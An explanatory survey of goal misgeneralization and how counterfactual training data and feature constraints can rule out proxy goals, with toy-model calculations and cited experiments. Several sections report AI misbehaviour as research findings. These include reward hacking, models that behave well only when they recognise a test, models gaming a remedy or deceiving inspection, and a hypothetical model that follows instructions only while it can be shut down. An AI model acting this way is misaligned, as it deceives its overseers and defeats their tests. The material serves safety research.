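# Counterfactual Training Data and Direct Constraints as Ways to Pin Down a Model's Intended Goal

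## How training can leave a goal undetermined

Machine-learning developers rarely write down in full what they want a model to do. They supply examples with correct answers, or a reward for good results, and an optimization procedure adjusts the model until it scores well. Usually several goals would earn that score. The intended goal is the one the designers want the model to pursue, including in situations training did not cover. A proxy goal earns almost the same score in training but leads to different behaviour elsewhere. Researchers have two broad ways to rule out proxy goals. They can change the training data so that the intended and proxy goals lead to different behaviour in training, or they can keep the same examples and constrain what the model relies on or how it reasons.

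A maze experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) shows the problem on a small scale. The researchers trained an agent by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The reward came from reaching a yellow diagonal line, placed at random in each maze. The researchers then put the agent in mazes that instead contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent went for the gem 89% of the time (n=102), not counting occasions when it had to cross the red line to get there.

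Nothing in training counted against choosing the yellow gem. The rewarded object was always a yellow line, so "go to the yellow thing" and "go to the line" earned identical scores in every training maze. Going for the gem is a mistake only if the designers wanted lines, and the training data did not record that intention.

### What counts as goal misgeneralization

Goal misgeneralization happens when a model keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for a proxy goal. Langosco and colleagues' formal test requires that the agent get low reward in the new environment and that its trajectory be more probable if it is optimizing a goal than if it is following an unoptimized routine. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, extend the idea beyond reinforcement learning and add the requirement that the model be capable of the intended goal in the new situation, meaning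 that a little tuning would get it to do the task well. If the model isn't capable, its failure counts as a lack of skill rather than goal misgeneralization.

Shah and colleagues show both kinds of failure in the same agent. It had learned to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order, often by following a partner bot that knew the order. When the researchers flipped its visual input upside down, the agent lost its skill, getting stuck near the top of the map and doing nothing coherent. When they swapped in a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent still moved around the obstacles well, but it followed the bot from one penalty to the next, even though it could observe its own past rewards. It ended with a large negative score, worse than the 0 or 1 it would usually have earned by doing nothing or moving at random.

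A wrongly written reward is a separate problem, which researchers call specification gaming or goal misspecification. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) traces specification gaming to an incorrect specification and goal misgeneralization to an underspecified one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives an example of an incorrect specification, in which AI systems trained on feedback about their answers became more persuasive to the people judging them but no more accurate. Langosco and colleagues suggest telling the two problems apart by how the bad behaviour scores on the reward the designers wrote for training. The score is high if the model is exploiting a bad reward and low if it has misgeneralized.

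The check requires a clear record of what training rewarded, which sometimes doesn't exist. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI language model trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Its training may have contained too few harmful questions to distinguish the intended goal from "give an informative answer". But the human raters were told to put helpfulness first, and they may have rewarded answers like that one, in which case the feedback was at fault. Shah and colleagues don't decide between these explanations.

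### Correct feedback does not break the tie

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that correct feedback is not enough to determine a model's goal. It calls a training environment ambiguous between two objectives when both have the same optimal policies (rules for choosing actions) on every training distribution. Suppose that somewhere outside training, every policy that is best for the rival objective is very bad for the intended one. Then a training method that could return any agent that performs optimally in training could return one that pursues the rival objective. The proof shows that this can happen, but not how often. In the paper's example, a model learns to judge whether code is correct from an engineer's labels, all of which are right. The model might learn to predict correctness or to predict what the engineer would say,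 and these predictions differ only on bugs too subtle for the engineer to catch.

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, produced the same kind of tie in language models. They turned school maths problems into multiple-choice questions and, in training, always put the correct answer at option A. Every reward was accurate. They also trained a control group of models on the same questions with the options shuffled. On a shuffled test set, the control version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, got about 67% right and chose A about a third of the time. The version trained with the correct answer always at A got 26% right and chose A 99% of the time.

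The model kept much of its mathematical skill. In about 29% of its test answers, the written reasoning reached the right number but the final choice was wrong. In one transcript from a slightly larger model, the reasoning correctly finds a price difference of $2, which is option D, but the model answers A. An auditor checking the training examples one at a time would find nothing wrong, because the flaw is a correlation across examples. The confound was deliberately obvious, and the larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems under the same reward, so a model trained on an ambiguous data set can learn the proxy goal but won't always do so.

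Even openly bad behaviour can leave the goal behind it unclear. Reward hacking, or gaming, means earning a high training score in a way the designers would reject. An Alignment Forum post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, points out that a general drive for reward, a long-term plan to gain power, and a collection of habits that happened to be rewarded could all produce the same hacks in training. The post argues that the habits are much less likely than the other two to lead a model to pursue an unprecedented strategy competently.

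### A model with two weights

The tie is easy to see in a model small enough to solve by hand. Let x1 be the feature the designers care about (shape, say) and x2 the one they don't (colour). Each is either 1 or −1. The model predicts a·x1 + b·x2, and the correct label is always x1. In training x2 always equals x1, just as yellow always went with line. The prediction on a training example is therefore (a + b)·x1, and the mean squared error is

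(a + b − 1)².

Any weights with a + b = 1 bring the training error to zero. The intended goal is a = 1, b = 0, but the pure proxy, a = 0, b = 1, fits exactly as well, and so does a = 7, b = −6. Even a million more examples of the same kind would not rule out any of these weights.

A distinguishing case is one where the intended goal and a proxy goal require different behaviour. In this example, the distinguishing case is x1 = 1, x2 = −1. The right answer is 1, the pure proxy gives −1, and in general the model predicts a − b.

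Something other than the data has to determine the weights. In plain gradient descent, each step adjusts every weight in the direction that lowers the error. The error depends only on the sum a + b, so every step changes a and b by the same amount and the difference a − b stays fixed. That difference is the model's prediction on the distinguishing case, so the random starting weights determine the trained model's behaviour there.

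Chance plays a similar part in real agents. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt the yellow-line maze in a simpler form and trained over 1,000 agents. Within each batch they changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the sequence of mazes. Most agents chose the yellow gem over a red line, but when the line was green, many chose the line and others still chose the gem. The agents receive an image as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is bright in both red and green. The results suggest that each agent learned, more or less arbitrarily, to detect its target mainly through one channel or another. If so, neither "colour" nor "shape" quite describes what they learned. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also found that in the original set-up, shrinking the image for the agent made lines invisible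 about half the time and gems only about a fifth of the time. When they fixed this, agents still preferred the gem to a red line, but the exact figure of 89% probably deserves little weight.

Which features end up driving an agent's choices also depends on the set-up. In the mazes used in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026), shape tended to matter more than colour. Brown and Young put agents through over 100 training pipelines and then offered them pairs of objects, many of which the agents had never seen. Giving each object a single score predicted which of the two an agent would pick more often in about 90% of held-out pairs, even though nothing in training had constrained those choices. Goals from an earlier stage of training also persisted after a later stage had rewarded something else. Brown and Young explain much of this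 with a model close to the one above, in which an object's value is a weighted sum of its features and the more salient features gain weight faster.

*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) analyses reinforcement learning on an idealized mixture of fixed policies. It proves that when several policies tie for the highest reward and others earn less, a tied policy that starts with more weight keeps gaining weight relative to one that starts with less.

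In the two-weight model, a small preference for small weights can represent all these influences. Adding a weight penalty of 0.1(a² + b²) to the mean squared error makes the best solution unique, at a = b = 0.48, because the penalty is smaller when the weight is split equally than when it is all on one input. Predictions on ordinary cases are then 0.95, close to the correct value of 1, but the prediction on the distinguishing case is 0, halfway between the two goals. Salience can shift that prediction toward the proxy. If x2 is made more salient by doubling it to 2 or −2, the same penalty puts more weight on x2, and the prediction on the distinguishing case falls to −0.59, which has the same sign as the proxy's prediction.

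### The two remedies

Using counterfactual training data means changing the examples so that the candidate goals would lead to different behavior. In the narrowest version, designers write counterfactual examples, which are copies of training examples with only one chosen feature changed. Looser versions vary whole training environments, as Langosco and colleagues did when they moved the coin in their CoinRun game. A direct constraint is a training signal on what the model relies on or how it reasons, not just on its final answer.

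In the two-weight model, the data remedy flips x2 in a fraction p of the training examples and keeps the label equal to x1. With the weight penalty still in place, the prediction on the distinguishing case is p / (p + 0.05). The constraint remedy uses the original data and adds 1·b² to the loss, which further penalizes reliance on x2.

| Training | a | b | Ordinary case (correct: 1) | Distinguishing case (correct: 1) |
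|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0 |
| x2 flipped in 2% of examples | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| x2 flipped in 10% | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| x2 flipped in 50% | 0.91 | 0 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Added penalty 1·b², no new data | 0.84 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.76 |

A few flipped examples help only modestly. When 2% of examples are flipped, a model that follows only the proxy has a mean squared error of 0.08, compared with 1 for a model that always predicts 0, so training puts little pressure on it to abandon the proxy. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general result. If the share of distinguishing cases in training is no larger than the shortfall from a perfect score that training tolerates, then some policy passes training and still fully pursues the proxy goal in deployment. How hard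 training pushes to fit the data therefore matters as much as the share of distinguishing cases. With the same 2% of flipped examples, cutting the weight penalty from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the prediction from 0.29 to 0.80.

The extra penalty on b brings the prediction to 0.76 without any new examples. A larger penalty moves the prediction towards 0.91, the value that flipping half the examples gives. In a neural network, no single weight represents colour, so designers usually use an attribution penalty instead, an added loss that grows when the model relies on features they have marked as irrelevant.

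Both remedies require someone to know that x2 is the wrong feature. The data remedy uses this knowledge to label the edited examples, and the constraint remedy uses it to choose which weight to penalize. Putting the extra penalty on the weight a by mistake makes the prediction on the distinguishing case −0.76. Flipping x2 in 10% of the examples but letting the label follow x2 makes it −0.67. In each case the training loss is exactly what it would have been with the right choice, so it does not reveal the mistake.

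Abdel Sadek and colleagues do not assume that anyone knows the proxy goal or the distinguishing cases beforehand, which leaves some room for automation. They do assume that the reward is reliable on those cases once training reaches them, but they concede that real reward functions may be wrong there. Shah and colleagues see the main difficulty with diverse data as anticipating every relevant kind of diversity before deployment. In their hypothetical example, an assistant that learned to book restaurant tables before the COVID-19 pandemic had no examples from which to learn that its user might prefer a video call.

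### Generalization, cost and resistance to gaming

Generalization is one of three useful measures for comparing the remedies. It is how far the model pursues the intended goal in situations that neither the original training nor the remedy covered. Suppose a third feature x3 also equals x1 throughout training, unnoticed. Flipping x2 in half the examples removes the reliance on x2, but the prediction is 0 when x3 alone disagrees with x1. With the penalty on b, the prediction in that case is 0.04. Both remedies correct the reliance on x2 but leave the model relying on x3.

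Either method can require labour to write and check examples, take computing time, and reduce performance on ordinary cases. In the two-weight model, the loss of performance is small, with ordinary predictions falling from 0.95 to 0.92 under the constraint and to 0.91 with half the examples flipped. The methods differ much more in labour, because someone has to produce each flipped example and check its label, whereas the constraint requires one decision about x2.

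Resistance to gaming is how hard it is for a model to satisfy the remedy while keeping the proxy goal. Suppose x3 is a second copy of x2, so that colour reaches the model by two routes. The penalty drives b down to 0.04, which looks like success, but x3 ends up with as much weight as x1. When both copies of the colour signal disagree with x1, the prediction is −0.04. This is better than the −0.32 from the weight penalty alone, but far short of the 0.76 the same remedy reached when colour had only one route. Shah and colleagues raise a similar worry about selecting models by inspecting their internal computation, which may produce a model that also deceives the inspection.

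Better data can still fail if a model can recognize its training examples. Barzdukas and colleagues built a small language model that mixed two personas. One answered questions tagged "Distribution: A" and refused those tagged B, and the other did the reverse. Reinforcement learning on the A questions alone raised accuracy on them from 40% to 63%, but accuracy on the same questions with the B tag fell from 40% to zero. Anyone checking only the A questions would have seen only improvement. The researchers created this split deliberately, and natural failures may look quite different.

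## Finding the rival goals and the cases that separate them

Both remedies require knowing which wrong goal to rule out. Designers can start by hand, listing the other goals that the training data would reward, building a case where those goals call for different behavior, and seeing which one the model follows.

*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which a prompt pairs Japan with Tokyo and France with Paris, and the task is to name the city that goes with the USA. "Name the capital" and "name the largest city" both fit the two pairs, but the capital rule gives Washington and the largest-city rule gives New York. Pairing Australia with Sydney and Turkey with Istanbul instead would eliminate the capital rule. But the list of rivals may still be incomplete. "Name the best-known city" also fits Sydney and Istanbul and gives New York for the USA,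 so that case doesn't separate it from the largest-city rule. Brazil probably would, because São Paulo is bigger than Rio de Janeiro but less famous.

Even with a good distinguishing case, a model's score can mislead unless it is compared with the score from pursuing the proxy goal alone. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent on a platform game of that name, in which the coin it had to collect was always at the right-hand end of the level. They then put the coin in random places. The agent collected it in 59.13% of the new levels, but a simple script that followed the proxy goal, moving and jumping to the right, collected it in 55.50%, because the coin was often on the way. In one level the trained agent went past the coin and kept jumping against the right-hand wall.

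### How much a distinguishing example is worth

Tong and colleagues also measured how much it helps to choose examples that separate the rivals. Their experiments use in-context learning, in which a language model learns a task from demonstrations in its prompt, without changes to its weights. In one task the model had to name the sport associated with a country, and in the other, the person associated with a company. For each task they wrote ten "identifying" demonstrations, which point strongly to one rule, and ten "ambiguous" ones, which several rules could explain. Both conditions used the same test questions and the same number of demonstrations. The table gives the accuracy of two Qwen3 models, with 30 billion and 235 billion parameters.

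| Task | Model | Ambiguous, 2 shown | Ambiguous, 8 shown | Identifying, 2 shown | Identifying, 8 shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 30B | 12.2% | 16.4% | 17.6% | 55.9% |
| Sports | 235B | 26.5% | 20.2% | 42.1% | 60.2% |
| People | 30B | 73.5% | 82.0% | 90.8% | 99.0% |
| People | 235B | 71.3% | 64.8% | 94.0% | 84.5% |

On the sports task, adding six ambiguous demonstrations barely changed either model's score, while adding six identifying ones raised the larger model's score by 18 points and the smaller model's by 38. On the people task, the advantage of identifying demonstrations was roughly the same with two demonstrations as with eight. The two pools may also differ in more than ambiguity. For instance, a distinctive national sport could be closer to the kind of answer scored as correct on the test.

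A second experiment by Tong and colleagues avoids that problem by using arithmetic on the remainders after division by 17. The hidden task is addition, and the rivals are subtraction and multiplication. The input (0, 0) gives 0 under all three, so it provides no evidence. Another 242 inputs give three different answers. The demonstrated answer is right 95% of the time and otherwise falls on one of the 16 wrong answers at random. A right answer to one of the 242 inputs is therefore 0.95 / (0.05/16) = 304 times as likely under addition as under either rival. The natural logarithm of 304 is 5.72, and allowing for the occasional wrong answer brings the average evidence down to 5.41. If a fraction λ of the demonstrations are identifying, the average evidence per demonstration is

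α = 5.41 · λ.

When λ is 0, no number of demonstrations helps. Tong and colleagues trained small neural networks to infer the task from demonstrations. After eight identifying demonstrations, the networks' average error was 0.063. After 32 demonstrations, about eight of them identifying, it was 0.132. The ambiguous demonstrations didn't reduce the error and may have increased it.

Their theory bounds the prediction error after N demonstrations by a term that shrinks like e^(−αN), plus whatever error the model has anyway. α depends on the rival goal that is hardest to distinguish from the intended one, so a thousand examples that rule out one proxy goal don't help rule out another that fits them all. These accuracies are for in-context learning and don't carry over to a model whose weights are changing, but in training, too, examples can only rule out the goals they conflict with.

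### Training models to disagree

An algorithm may be able to find a rival goal that nobody has thought of. Training several models on the same data usually fails, because each one tends to learn the same easy feature. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) introduced DivDis, a method that forces the models to differ.

Suppose every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand. The designers also have unlabelled photographs from the setting where they will use the model, including some cows on sand. DivDis trains one network with two or more output heads, each of which makes its own prediction from shared features. Every head must label the training photographs correctly. On the unlabelled photographs, an added loss pushes the heads' predictions towards statistical independence. This loss is their mutual information,

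I = Σ p(y1, y2) · log[ p(y1, y2) / (p(y1) · p(y2)) ],

where p(y1, y2) is how often one head answers y1 while the other answers y2. It is zero when one head's answer gives no information about the other's. Simply rewarding opposite answers would not do, since a head could contradict its partner everywhere while using exactly the same feature. A further term stops a head from giving every unlabelled photograph the same label. With luck, one head ends up classifying by animal and another by background.

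Someone then has to choose between the heads. DivDis ranks the unlabelled photographs by how much the heads disagree, and a person labels the top few and keeps the head that is most accurate on them. Lee and colleagues tested this on bird photographs, using training data in which waterbirds always appeared over water and land birds over land. Accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background was 82.4% with DivDis, against 34.8% for an ordinary pair of models. Choosing between the ordinary models by the same labelling procedure raised this only to 36.0%, so the labels help only if training has already produced a head that performs well. DivDis with four labels also beat two fine-tuning methods that used 128. Each training step takes roughly twice the usual time and memory because the network also processes the unlabelled images.

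DivDis finds goals that fit the data. An existing model may have learned any of them, and running it on the cases where the heads disagree can show which.

The method also depends heavily on which unlabelled data the designers have. Suppose two classes are equally common, and the intended and proxy goals disagree on half the unlabelled cases. Two heads that had learned exactly those goals would have zero mutual information, the value DivDis trains for. If the goals disagree on a quarter of the cases, the same pair scores 0.13, and if they disagree on a tenth, 0.37. If they disagree on every case, the pair scores 0.69, the worst possible value, even though both heads are exactly right. D-BAT, a related method from *Agree to Disagree* (2022), trains models to disagree as much as they can on the unlabelled data, so it is best suited to goals that disagree everywhere.

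*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) measured how much this sensitivity lowers accuracy. On images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck, accuracy fell by up to 30 points as the unlabelled data moved away from the mix that suited each method best. On other image data, accuracy was up to 20 points lower with the second-best network design or pretraining than with the best. Benoit and colleagues also saw no meaningful improvement from using more than two heads. Lee and colleagues' earlier result had suggested that more heads would find more rivals, because on a toy problem 20 heads could cover the whole range of straight-line rules that fit the data.

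Armstrong and colleagues applied the idea to reinforcement learning, and knew of no earlier attempt to do so. After ordinary training, their CoinRun agent explored 50 levels with displaced coins, mostly by moving right, and received no reward information. An algorithm called ACE compared the images the agent saved with rewarded and unrewarded images from training, and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person could then look at a typical high-scoring image for each and choose the coin, which takes a single bit of feedback. After further training on the chosen function, the agent collected the coin in 71.70% of levels. A version that skipped the human choice and pursued the average of both candidates collected it in 65.42%. The search found the right goal without any new rewards, but the paper's subtitle overstates the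 result by claiming to solve goal misgeneralization, since the test covered one game with one well-known rival goal.

ACE was proprietary at the time. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, set out a version for classifiers that relaxes the requirement on the unlabelled data. It finds the cases on which the heads already disagree most and trains them to disagree more confidently only on those cases. Designers need to supply only a minimum for the share of cases on which they expect the goals to differ. Across six data sets, a minimum of 10% gave the best results of any method when the true share was 10%, but performance dropped as the share rose. A minimum of 50% did best when the true share was at least that high and poorly when it was lower. Results therefore still depend on the designers' guess, although the paper offers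 a way to estimate the share without labels. In an early test on language models, ACE detected faked measurements about as well as existing methods that had more information.

Other work tries to remove the need for suitable unlabelled data. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) needs no separate unlabelled set, and *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles* (Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues) uses image-generating diffusion models to help diversify the ensemble.

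Researchers now also use disagreement to check reward models, which score outputs to train another model. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) reports that researchers use several reward models at once and either reduce the reward where they disagree or send the disputed comparisons to human annotators. One earlier method, Adv-RM, trains a generator to produce outputs that one reward model scores highly but a second does not. This produces cases that separate the two models on demand, but a person still has to decide which model is right.

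### Forbidding the features a model has already used

*Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) introduced an earlier way to search for rivals that needs no unlabelled data. Its "find another explanation" procedure starts with an ordinary classifier. For each training example, it computes the input gradient, which measures how much a small change in each part of the input would change the prediction. It marks the parts with the largest gradients, typically those at least 67% as large as the maximum. It then trains another classifier with an attribution penalty on the marked parts, adds the parts that the new classifier relies on to those already marked, and repeats. The search ends when accuracy drops or the explanations stop changing.

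Ross and colleagues tested this method on tiny coloured images that two rules could classify equally well. One rule was that the four corner pixels were all the same colour, and the other was that the three pixels in the middle of the top row were all different colours. Ordinary training found the corner rule from every random start. When the researchers penalized reliance on the corners, the next classifier used the top row. When they penalized both, the third classifier did no better than guessing, as it should have, because the data contained no third rule.

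The procedure produces a short list of classifiers that are accurate for different reasons, and an expert picks one. It works best when the rival features occupy different parts of the input. In the maze experiment, the colour and shape of the yellow line came from the same pixels, so a penalty on those pixels would discourage the agent from using either. Methods that compare gradients have done worse than methods that compare predictions. Lee and colleagues' reimplementation of a gradient-based method scored 33.4% on the bird photographs, no better than an ordinary pair of models.

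### Keeping some cases out of training

Designers need to hold some of the good distinguishing cases back from training. Once a model has trained on a case, a correct answer may mean only that it has memorized the case or learned an exception to the proxy goal. The held-out cases should also differ in kind from the training ones. In the small linear model, a test set of only new x2 flips would have missed the remaining reliance on x3.

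Choosing between models uses up cases too. Suppose 20 heads guess independently at random, and a person labels four cases with two possible answers each. The chance that at least one head gets all four right is 1 − (15/16)^20, or about 72%. With 16 labels, the number Lee and colleagues normally used, that chance falls to about 0.03%. Even then, the winner's score on the cases used to choose it is biased upward, so a fair estimate needs new cases.

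Reporting results separately for each kind of case also helps. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025) re-examined standard tests on which models with better accuracy on familiar data also did better on unfamiliar data. That pattern had suggested that misleading features were rarely a problem in practice. The paper found that averaging had hidden coherent groups of examples within these tests for which the pattern did not hold.

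### When a model recognizes the test

Holding cases back does not help much if the model can detect that they are tests. A model that pursues the intended goal in tests and the proxy goal elsewhere behaves correctly on every case it recognizes as a test, so more cases of that kind can't rule out this possibility. In Barzdukas and colleagues' two-persona model, the cue was an explicit tag, but a real model might rely on subtler cues. Distinguishing cases are especially likely to be recognizable as tests, because situations in which two goals call for different behaviour are often unusual or contrived.

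Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Anthropic described an example in its 2025 system card, or safety report, for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model recognized many of Anthropic's alignment tests as tests and generally behaved unusually well when it did. When the researchers suppressed internal representations linked to this recognition, misaligned behaviour became more common in some tests. At least part of the good behaviour therefore depended on the model believing it was being tested. Training on scenarios that resembled the tests seems to have strengthened this recognition. Anthropic tried to reduce evaluation awareness in a later model, Claude Opus 4.5, with little success.

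Such tests can still reveal a problem if a model pursues the proxy goal even when it recognizes the test. Good behaviour is much harder to interpret, because the model may have recognized the test even if it never mentions it.

### Rivals that stay hidden

All of these methods miss a rival goal that agrees with the intended one on every available case. Benoit and colleagues point out that DivDis and D-BAT should fall to chance as the goals' disagreement on the unlabelled data disappears, because no cases remain on which the models can be trained to differ. Choosing among the models afterwards can't recover a goal that none of them learned. "Find another explanation" can produce a rival without cases where the goals disagree, but an expert then has to recognize from the explanation alone that the rival is wrong.

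Some distinguishing cases are impossible to build safely. For example, a model might follow instructions only while its developers can shut it down. Testing that directly would mean giving up that ability. A simulation is safe, but it works only if the model treats it as real.

In other situations the designers can build the case but can't label it correctly. With Friedl and colleagues' code-checking model, DivDis might well produce one head that predicts whether the code is correct and another that predicts the engineer's verdict, and pick a program with a subtle bug as the case to label. The engineer would miss the bug and call the program correct, and DivDis would then keep the head that predicts the engineer's verdict. More labels from the same engineer would add evidence for the wrong head.

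## Writing counterfactual examples

Once designers know which proxy goal to rule out and can correctly label the cases that separate it from the intended goal, they can add such cases to the training data. They usually create them by editing examples they already have.

### Two kinds of edit

The training data for a reward model usually consist of preference pairs, each with a question, two answers and a label for the better answer. Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg for a firm yolk. Answer A, which the raters prefer, is "About ten minutes. Lower the egg into boiling water, and move it to cold water when the time is up." Answer B is "About six minutes", which would leave the yolk soft. A is both more accurate and longer than B, so the label fits "prefer the accurate answer" and "prefer the long answer" equally well.

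A label-changing edit alters a feature that should matter and changes the label to match. Here the edit could be as small as changing "ten minutes" in A to "one minute". A then describes a nearly raw egg, so B is the better answer even though it is much shorter. A model that picks the longer answer gets this pair wrong.

A label-keeping edit changes a feature that should not matter, but not the label. For instance, a writer could pad B: "Thanks for asking! Lots of home cooks wonder about this, and everyone seems to have a different opinion. The answer is about six minutes." B is now longer than A but still wrong, so A remains the better answer, and a preference for length again gives the wrong result. Padding the worse answer is safer than trimming the better one, because cutting A down to "About ten minutes" would also remove the advice about cold water, which some raters might value.

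In the two-weight model, these edits are interchangeable. Flipping x2 and keeping the label gives an error of (a − b − 1)², and flipping x1 together with the label gives (−a + b + 1)², which is the same quantity. They have different effects when the designers want the model to use more than one feature. Suppose r is a second relevant feature, and x1, r and x2 all equal the label in the original data. With the same weight penalty of 0.1 as before, the best weights are:

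| Training | Weight on x1 | Weight on r | Weight on x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| x2 flipped in half the examples, label kept | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0 |
| x1 and the label flipped in half the examples | 0.91 | 0 | 0 |

Both edits remove the reliance on x2, but the label-changing edit also removes the reliance on r. It changes the label while leaving r the same, so across the whole data set r predicts the label no better than x2 does. This problem occurred in practice when people wrote the edits.

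### Edits written by people

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, hired crowd workers to edit examples from two language tasks so that their labels changed. In one task, a model judges whether a film review is positive or negative. Workers rewrote each review so that the opposite label applied, keeping it coherent and avoiding unnecessary changes. One worker changed the "worst" scene in a sports film to the "wildest" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. The other task was natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "Students are inside of a lecture hall" implies "Students are indoors". A worker replaced the second sentence with "Students are on the soccer field" to make it a contradiction.

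A linear classifier trained on 1,700 original reviews got 80% of the original test reviews right but only 51% of the edited ones, which is about chance. It had learned to count words such as "romantic" as positive and "horror" as negative. The editors kept those words when they reversed a review's verdict, so the words no longer predicted the label when the original and edited reviews were combined. Trained on both versions, the classifier scored 84% on original reviews and 87% on edited ones.

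The edits also helped on reviews from other sources. Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT, a pretrained language model, on 3,400 reviews, half of them edited, and compared it with BERT trained on 3,400 ordinary reviews. The model trained on the half-edited set scored higher on both Amazon reviews (85.1% versus 80.0%) and Yelp reviews (89.4% versus 85.3%).

Workers in the pilot studies spent about five minutes on each review and four on each sentence. Kaushik and colleagues paid 65 cents per edit and 15 cents per check. The total was $10,778.14, or roughly 94 cents for each of the approximately 11,500 edits in the final data sets.

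Later tests on natural language inference were less encouraging. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained RoBERTa, a stronger relative of BERT, on the earlier study's 8,300 original and edited sentence pairs, and separately on 8,300 ordinary pairs. On sentences from other kinds of text, the model trained on the edited data was more accurate than one trained on the 1,700 originals alone, but no more accurate than the one trained on ordinary pairs.

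Lack of variety may be part of the reason. An edited copy repeats most of its original, and the edited set contained 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set. Huang and colleagues also note that crowd workers seem to take about as long to edit an example as to write a new one, so there is no obvious reason to pay for edits as training data. They still recommend edited examples for testing models. Experts on one earlier project needed 17 to 50 hours per thousand edits to make such tests.

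### Features the editors did not think of

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, traced the disappointing results to the effect that feature r shows. In one of their examples, a lady stands next to her two children, who are eating pizza. An editor makes the second sentence false by changing "eating" to "drinking". A model can fit both versions by looking only at the verb, but it will then miss the contradiction if the second sentence has three children instead of two. Ordinary data might have taught it to use numbers as well as verbs.

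To test this, Joshi and He sorted the existing edits into six types, such as inserting words, replacing words and changing numbers, and trained RoBERTa on 1,400 examples of a single type. The model trained on insertions got 79% of insertion cases right, compared with 75% for a model trained on ordinary data. It did worse than that model on negation (55% compared with 69%) and word replacement (68% compared with 75%). They also prove, for a linear model, that editing too small a share of the relevant features can give a larger error than not editing at all.

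Adding more types of edit while keeping the total at 1,400 examples raised accuracy on unfamiliar text. Collecting more edits from the same pool helped much less, and beyond about 2,000 examples ordinary data did better. The editors may have kept making the same kinds of change. Individual editors also seem to notice different things. When two of Kaushik and colleagues' workers edited the same review, the places they changed overlapped by only about a quarter.

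The edits even strengthened a proxy. Words such as "no" and "not" already tended to appear in contradictions in the original data, and they did so more often in the edited data. Joshi and He tested models on sentences with an added phrase that contained "not" but did not change the right answer. Models trained on the edited data were 50% accurate, compared with 58% for models trained on the same amount of ordinary data.

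Language models can supply some of the missing variety. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) used them to generate looser edits, which changed more of each text and varied the wording. In some settings, these edits worked better than the human-written ones for judging whether reviews were positive or negative.

### Borrowing answers from other questions

Reward models can easily learn to treat length as a proxy for quality because raters often prefer long answers. In the 700,000 preference pairs used in *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), the preferred answer was longer about 60% of the time. A reward model that only counted words would therefore predict preferences better than chance, and any model trained against it would learn to write long answers.

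The robust reward model (RRM) method creates counterfactual examples without rewriting any answers. For each question, it takes the preferred and rejected answers to two other randomly chosen questions. Pairing each of the question's own two answers with each of these four gives eight new pairs, in which the on-topic answer is labeled as preferred. Pairing the four off-topic answers with each other gives six more, which the method labels as ties because none of them addresses the question.

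With the egg question, a long, well-formatted answer about tax law would lose to "About six minutes" and tie with a short answer about tax law. Length and formatting are then much weaker predictors of which answer wins. Nobody has to list the irrelevant features, because the borrowed answers already differ in style. The six ties are counterfactual examples in an unusual sense, because only the question changes.

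Most of the new pairs are too easy to be useful. Liu and colleagues ran an ordinary reward model on half of them and kept the pairs where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. Adding these to the original data gave 2.4 million training pairs.

Average accuracy on RewardBench, a test of whether a reward model picks the better of two answers, rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. Accuracy rose 14 points on the hard chat questions but fell 4 points on the reasoning questions. A chatbot trained with the new reward model wrote answers averaging 1,723 characters, down from 2,416, and its length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 rose from 33% to 52%. The ties contributed little, since without them the adjusted win rate was still 51.7% and the score on another chat benchmark was slightly higher.

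Liu and colleagues also created an artificial proxy by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the preferred answers in training. When the reward models then picked the best of several answers, some with the same opening, the opening influenced RRM's choices less than the ordinary model's.

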